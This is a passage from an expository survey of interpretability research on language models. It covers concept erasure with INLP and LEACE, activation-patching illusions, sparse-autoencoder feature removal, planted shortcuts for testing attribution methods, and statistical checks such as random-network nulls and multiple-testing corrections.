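Suppose the representation is (y, y) and the probe reads only the first number. Projecting that number out leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number without error. If the rest of the model reads only the first number, its output becomes the same for every input. If it reads only the second, its output doesn't change. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y is still in the representation. INLP would find the second copy in its next round. LEACE would remove both copies at once by moving every vector to the overall average.

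To see how often this happens, Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five types on three artificial tasks. The tasks were to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones (parity), how a series of swaps and rotations had rearranged three items, and how deeply brackets were nested. Each probe predicted what its network had to track. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 2 percentage points of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

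Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions, or up to 256 in two larger pretrained models, and measured

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

The table gives averages over four training runs. Mamba models are an alternative to transformers, and Pythia-160M is a small language model.

| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative drop, INLP | Relative drop, random |
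|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Rearrangement, small transformer | 96 | 19% (17%) | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 54% (50%) | 71% | 2% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 64% (50%) | 89% | 1% |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 | 42% (9%) | 92% | 42% |

On parity and rearrangement, removing a single direction had cost the small networks at most 4.9%, according to the main results. INLP cost them between 78 and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network. (The paper's appendix gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two parity networks, so the contrast may be smaller than the main results suggest.)

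These tasks test the method well because the probed property is also the output the network must produce. A network that outputs the parity must represent it somewhere, so a near-zero effect in the layer that feeds the output is almost certainly a false negative.

The random control matters most for brackets. Removing 100 of a small network's 128 directions at random lowered the transformer's performance by 59%. The difference was much clearer when Jiang removed only 32 directions, which lowered performance by 83% with INLP and 4% with random directions. Random directions can also be too weak a control if they carry little of the variation in the activations. Jiang therefore compared single probe directions with random ones of similar variance, and removing those random directions lowered performance by at most 0.4%.

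The results may not carry over to large text classifiers. Even in the two pretrained models, INLP brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, and the drops varied widely between runs. Jiang treats the drops in those models as a lower limit on the drop that complete erasure would cause.

### When erasure damages the task itself

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) describes the opposite error, in which the eraser also removes features that the model needs for its task.

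Suppose a model represents a biography by two numbers, (profession, gender). A classifier predicts "professor" if the first is positive and "nurse" if it is negative, so it ignores gender. In the training data, most professors are men, whose second number is positive, and most nurses are women.

A gender probe could be perfectly accurate using only the second number. But training tends to favour a wide margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If profession and gender agree in those examples, giving profession some weight widens the margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in that case, a probe trained for the widest margin will use both numbers.

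Say the probe's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out changes two professors, a man and a woman, as follows:

(1, 2) → (−0.32, 0.24)

(1, −2) → (1.6, −1.2)

The classifier now labels the man a nurse and the woman a professor. The erasure made it depend on gender, which it had not used before. An experimenter who saw the accuracy fall would conclude that the classifier had been using gender. Both edited vectors also lie on a single line through zero, so a second round of INLP could remove that line and turn everyone's vector into (0, 0).

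Kumar and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa classifiers trained only on examples where a signal had the same value, so that the classifiers could not learn it. One classifier decided whether an MNLI pair was a contradiction, and the signal was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Erasing negation eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing when negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for INLP, but not when the two were uncorrelated. In two similar experiments on tweets, where the signals were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

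Stopping INLP early is not a safe remedy. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentences with such words were usually longer. At one level of correlation between length and number words, by the time accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, which was more than it did before the erasure.

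A random control does not reveal this problem, because random directions are unlikely to coincide with the task features. Elazar and colleagues had a second control that might. They gave the erased property back to BERT as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech, so INLP had probably not destroyed much else that the model needed. For grammatical relations it returned only to 74%. (The labels and retraining raise accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been erased.)

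LEACE avoids the slanted probe, but it still changes the profession number when gender and profession are correlated. If most professors are men, the average profession number differs between men and women, and LEACE has to remove that difference to make gender unreadable to every linear probe. A better remedy is to fit the eraser on data where the property and the task label are unrelated, when such data exists. Another is to erase the property separately within each task class, for example among nurses and among professors.

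### Dormant pathways

Editing activations can also produce an effect that has no counterpart in the model's normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second, called dormant, could affect the output but is always 0.

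The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third number. Projecting out v changes h to (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0 for every input. The network appears to depend completely on v only because the edit has moved variation from the disconnected number to the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues studied a related intervention called activation patching. It replaces what h contains in the direction v, rather than deleting it, with the amount from a run on another input. If the network receives 1 and the patch comes from a run on 5, the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, as if v carried the input.

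Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which can complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". They searched one part of layer 8 for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole part, including that direction, increased it by 8%. After they removed the component of the direction that has no connection to the output, patching the direction reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

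Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this last check also rejects good explanations. In the three-number network, the check removes 80% of the effect of patching h₃, the number that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues think such cases reflect how networks spread information over many numbers. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share this signal, so changing one should rarely reverse the answer.

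The comparison with the whole-component patch does not depend on that check. Replacing all the activations in that part of layer 8 with its normal activations for the other text did not weaken the preference. That part therefore contributes little to the choice of name in normal use, even if changing a single direction within it can affect the choice.

### Removing features from a sparse autoencoder

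INLP and LEACE both need labels for the property they erase, so they can only remove a signal that someone already suspects. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) remove signals from a classifier without such labels. The classifier takes as input the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They estimate which sparse autoencoder features most affect the classifier's output. A person then inspects these features, decides which ones are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to 0.

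They tested this on a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses based on their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The table gives the results on a balanced test set. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
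|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons removed instead of features | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

General damage could make the outputs match gender less often, but we would not expect it to make them match profession more often. The 27-point improvement is therefore good evidence that the classifier had relied on the removed features and that they carried mostly gender. The row with retraining shows what a classifier can do with the remaining features, not what the original classifier did.

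Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this procedure into a test of the autoencoders themselves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the right property − original accuracy)

Marks and colleagues' result corresponds to a score of 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and removed up to 50 features. Two newer types of autoencoder, TopK and JumpReLU, did better than the standard type. *SAEBench* (2025), a broader set of tests for autoencoders, includes a version that uses a gender probe instead of a judge to select the features to remove.

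A second test measures side effects. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each of several classes, remove the features most important to one probe, and check whether the others keep their accuracy. TopK and JumpReLU did better again, but the best number of active features per text differed from the first test, and there was no clear rule for how many features to remove. In both tests, a linear probe reads the edited activations directly, so the scores don't show whether the language model itself uses the features to produce text.

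Autoencoders also miss some of the variance in the activations. Those in Marks and colleagues' experiments missed between 1 and 15% of it. A signal in the missed part would remain even if you removed every feature.

### What a drop and a null each support

If erasing a signal hurts performance more than a random edit does, the output depends on what the eraser removed. Attributing the damage to the named property requires further evidence. *LEACE* reports erasing part of speech at every layer of seven language models. The number of bits LLaMA-7B needed to encode each byte of text rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure had no measurable effect. The paper takes such results as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech.

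But for three of the four Pythia models, the figure rose above 2.66 bits, which is what a model would need if it used only word frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that. Some of the damage probably came from activations unlike any the later layers had received in training, much as a broken sentence can cause a classifier to make errors. A drop in performance is better evidence that the model uses a property when the errors are the kind that losing it should cause, as with BERT's determiners or the predictions on biographies that no longer followed gender.

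If the output doesn't change after erasure, the first check is whether a new probe can still recover the property. Even if it can't, the property may survive in a nonlinear form. In one of Jiang's parity runs, INLP removed 23 directions and a new linear probe then scored 51.4%, yet the network was as accurate as before. The edit was to the network's last layer, so the output depended only on the edited activations, which must still have contained the parity in a form the linear probe missed.

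Later layers can also restore information that an eraser has hidden. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. So if erasing a property from an early layer has no effect, that does not show that the model works without the property.

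Erasing a property across a whole dataset can leave it readable within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be unreadable across all biographies but still readable among those of nurses. In another experiment on biographies, *LEACE* reports the gap between how well a profession classifier recognised men and women in the same profession. Erasing gender lowered this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158, although no linear probe could predict gender from those activations better than a constant guess.

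## How can the experiment itself be checked?

Researchers rarely know which signals a classifier uses, so they usually can't compare their findings with the right answer. The random labels, placebo edits and newly trained probes described in earlier sections each guard against one kind of error. A broader check is to run the whole analysis on a case where the answer is known, either because someone planted a signal or because there is no signal to find.

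### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared attribution methods in six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut.
2. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert the shortcut, set each label to match it, and add the copies to the training data. Build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
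4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Score the words of the test texts with each attribution method.
6. Count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

The shortcuts consisted of special tokens that never occur in the original texts, and they came in three types:

- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if another special token is also present.
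- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The texts were film-review excerpts from SST-2, full reviews from IMDb, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. For the last two types of clue, Bastings and colleagues also put single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not reveal the label.

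In step 4, every model trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The 50% score shows that the other words in these texts were no help, so the planted tokens must have produced the near-perfect scores. This gives a known answer about what the models relied on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that words people mark as important can't provide such an answer. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the shortcut.

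The table gives precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. It counts only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The ranges cover the three datasets. The models were BERT and LSTMs, an older type of network than BERT.

| Attribution method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 37–100% | 50–56% | 99% | 87–100% |
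| Gradient, average of its numbers | 25–59% | 20–60% | 41% | 38–45% |
| Gradient × word vector | 100% | 35–92% | 29–59% | 31–58% |
| Integrated gradients, best general setting for BERT | 100% | 71–87% | 69–99% | 47–71% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100% | 66–85% | 98–100% | 59–88% |

No method was best in every case. The length of the gradient was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only one of the two tokens. Multiplying the gradient by the word vector found every single token for the LSTM but did badly on BERT. A method's success on the simplest shortcut also didn't reliably predict its success on the others.

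Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its residual connections carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they did not test this. Small changes in settings also had large effects. Averaging the numbers in a gradient did much worse than taking its length, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel in the average. LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, which the classifiers had not seen in training on the task. All the results come from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little, but a gap between 99% and 29% is unlikely to be due to chance.

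### Do planted signals resemble natural ones?

These shortcuts were unusually clear because they never indicated the wrong label and appeared in about a sixth of the training examples. Natural cues such as "sleeping" in SNLI are rarer and less reliable, and they occur alongside many other cues.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue, the names of actors in film reviews. They trained GPT-2 as a sentiment classifier on 24,862 reviews, with one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They tested the same reviews with different names. When the names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, the name from the negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the name from the positive reviews lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. At 1%, the model got every review with a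 misleading name wrong. A name that appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched its usual label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. These are averages over four training runs.

Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether attribution scores could distinguish the planted name from a random one. LIME did this better than integrated gradients. Their own method, which adds up how much each word contributes to the label through certain attention heads, ranked the names about as well as LIME and separated their scores more widely. But they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, so the test favours their method. They also compared the methods on names that always went with one label, so the results don't show how well any of them finds an unreliable cue.

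Results from a related problem suggest that clean cues make the task too easy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on invented facts, so researchers know which training documents taught each fact. Methods for tracing a fact to its source consistently did worse when several documents contained the fact or when similar documents were present.

Researchers still often plant signals because natural ones rarely come with a known answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) acknowledges that its cue, an authority's statement in favour of a wrong option, is artificial, and explains that using an artificial cue made its causal role measurable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on implanted behaviours can vary with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

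Grammar provides a more natural way to know which words should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, so an attribution method should give "keys" a high score. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) introduces a dataset for this kind of test. The test is valid only if the model follows the rule, because a faithful method would look wrong if the model chose the right verb for another reason.

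A researcher can also plant a word that predicts the label only in the test data, so the model has had no chance to learn the connection. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise certain keywords, then puts an irrelevant word such as "peach" in 95% of the positive test texts. A method that gives "peach" a high score may be describing the data instead of the model. The high score counts as an error only if adding "peach" doesn't change the model's output, because a neural network can react to an irrelevant word.

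### A second model and an untrained one

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran two tests on classifiers for financial headlines, film-review excerpts, full film reviews and biographies. Each classifier was a pretrained network, such as BERT or RoBERTa, with new layers on top. In the first test, they trained a second model in the same way but started the new layers from different random weights. In the second, they replaced the finished classifier's top layers with layers that had random weights.

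They compared the quarter of the words that each model's attribution scores ranked highest:

overlap = (words in both lists) / (words in either list)

If two lists of ten words share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 67%. Two random quarters of a long text would overlap by about 14%. The table gives averages over 16 combinations of dataset and network.

| Attribution method | Overlap with second trained model | Overlap with random top layers |
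|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two models can make the same predictions while relying on different words. One may rely on "refund" and the other on "money back", and then faithful attribution scores should differ. Zafar and colleagues treat their two trained models as equivalent because the models made the same prediction for the vast majority of texts, so they count the differences in attribution scores as a failure of the attribution methods. Their result does show that an explanation of one trained model may not hold for another.

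The gradient results in the last column are more worrying. Random top layers contain no learned information about sentiment or professions, so any overlap between the two lists must come from the pretrained network below or from the method itself. Because the pretrained network kept its weights, this test is milder than one with a fully random model.

Zafar and colleagues also deleted words in order of their scores until the prediction changed. For BERT on SST-2, this took 22% of the words with SHAP's ranking and 61% with a random one. When the top layers were random, SHAP's ranking still took only about half as many deletions as a random one. They recommend reporting the result with random layers as a baseline. An untrained classifier's output also depends on some words more than others, and a faithful method should find them, so this result is not evidence against SHAP, but it means that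 a good deletion score is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything.

### Testing against a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of spots tested in the brain, so it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, and that researchers should test each finding against a null hypothesis, such as that a random network would also produce it.

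For a probe, they repeat the analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

In a test on BERT with 1,000 sentences from IMDb, linear probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer was their accuracy distinguishable from that of probes on 100 random networks. A random network's activations still record which words a text contains, so a probe can learn that "awful" marks a negative review. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it, so the result doesn't show that BERT's training added nothing.

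When probed for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random networks. Méloux and colleagues caution that the other layers still contain this information, much of which comes from the input vectors. In a third experiment, they used probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For comparison, they kept the model's input vectors and randomised only the later layers. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added to the geographic information already in the input vectors.

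The choice of null therefore depends on the question. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, and randomizing all but the input vectors tests what the later layers add. Shuffling the labels tests whether the procedure, including any search for the best layer, finds patterns in meaningless labels. Shuffling would not have revealed the problem with sentiment, because the real labels depend on the words and a random network preserves information about the words.

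Beating a random network doesn't rule out other explanations of the same result. Méloux and colleagues describe a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal numbers, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Keeping only A preserves the output, and so does keeping only B. The explanations "the network uses only A" and "the network uses only B" therefore fit equally well and are equally simple. But when the input is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, so neither explanation is complete. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions like this to try.

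### Two hundred unrelated cues

Suppose an auditor tests 200 cues, none of which has any connection with the classifier's output, and counts a result as a finding if p is below 0.05. On average, the number of false findings is

200 × 0.05 = 10

If an auditor tests 200 cues at the 5% significance level and the classifier relies on none of them, an average of ten will still appear significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. An auditor who reports only the "significant" cues makes chance results look like discoveries.

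False findings can still be common when some cues do affect the output. If 20 of the 200 cues affect it and the test detects 80% of them, the auditor gets 16 true findings and about 9 false ones from the other 180 cues, so more than a third of the findings are false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests it becomes 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5% but misses more of the real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k for which

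p ≤ 0.05 × k / 200

and accepts all the results up to that rank.

Gardner and colleagues tested SNLI's 28,000 words for artifacts at a 1% significance level, using a Bonferroni correction. Without it, they would have flagged about 280 words even if none were artifacts. On a smaller scale, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for 116 sparse autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 4 of 8 tests remained significant for a linear classifier and 2 of 7 for a small neural network. For the linear classifier, SHAP scores were weakly correlated with the size of the effects (0.26), but not with their direction (−0.05).

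Corrections for multiple testing work only if the researcher counts every test. A researcher who tries every combination of 12 layers, three replacement rules and two token positions has run 72 tests, even if the report describes only the best one.

Another simple check is to repeat the test on held-out data. If the auditor finds ten false cues and retests them on new texts at the 5% level, on average only about 0.5 of them will pass, or 0.25 if the effect must also have the same direction. But a confound present in both samples will still pass. For instance, the line breaks in the arXiv abstracts would have separated human from machine texts in any held-out part of the same data.

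### How many training runs and examples?

Testing one model on more texts makes the estimate for that model more precise, but doesn't measure how much the result varies between training runs. Suppose a classifier's measured reliance on a cue has a standard deviation of 3 points across random seeds. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then about ±7.5 points with three runs and about ±2.1 with ten. Researchers need multiple runs to support a claim about BERT in general, but not to audit a single deployed classifier.

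For comparisons between probes, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use McNemar's test, which considers only the examples on which two probes differ:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of examples that only the first probe gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. On 1,000 examples, an accuracy difference of 2 percentage points is significant if b = 50 and c = 30 (χ² = 5), but not if b = 110 and c = 90 (χ² = 2). Accuracy figures alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the difference is significant.

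Zhu and colleagues then measured statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference, by repeatedly drawing samples from a large dataset. They aimed for a power of at least 0.8.

| Comparison | Typical difference | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a deliberately damaged BERT, swapped words | about 13 points | 256 |
| BERT and GloVe, verb tense | about 3 points | 4,096 (1,024 were too few) |
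| Linear probe and small MLP on BERT, swapped words | about 1 point | more than 16,384 |

The training sets were four times as large as the test sets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two probes in the last comparison may be equally good, in which case no amount of data would show a difference between them.

They also propose a formula for estimating the training data needed from a small pilot study, but its estimates are unreliable. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot. The formula also uses the wrong number of possible probes. A probe with 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, has (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible settings, but the formula uses 2³² × 769. With the correct count, an estimate of about 22,000 examples becomes nearly 8 million, when a few thousand were clearly enough in practice. Simulating the comparison on pilot data,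 as in the table, is the more useful part of their work.

### Naming a direction from its top examples

Statistical corrections don't protect against an analyst who sees patterns too easily. To find out what a neuron or direction represents, researchers often read the texts that activate it most strongly and look for a common feature.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that researchers who study a neuron using only one collection of text can reach a convincing but wrong description of what it responds to. The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most strongly activated it began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

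To see how common this was, two annotators read groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a single neuron, strongly activated a random direction, or were sampled at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the randomly sampled groups. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they were not evidence that a neuron had a special role, because random directions showed patterns about as often. Across four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

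Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often similar and share a topic, but these sentences differ between collections. The annotators also varied in how many patterns they found per direction, from an average of 0.56 for one to 1.6 for another.

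Some directions had a more consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it across all four collections. That is still far above what chance would produce across all four, but it means that most of the apparent meanings were limited to particular collections.

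One recommendation is to test every interpretation on several datasets. A stricter test is to write a description of what activates a direction in the model, then use it to predict which new texts will activate that direction. Researchers now often leave this test to a language model, which can introduce shortcuts of its own. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored tests in which a language model reads a description of a GPT-2 feature and judges whether the right tokens in a text are marked. A rule that ignored the description and only checked whether the middle token was marked scored higher than the language models. On texts without this cue, another automated scorer still succeeded with the real descriptions, but scored near zero when the descriptions were shuffled.
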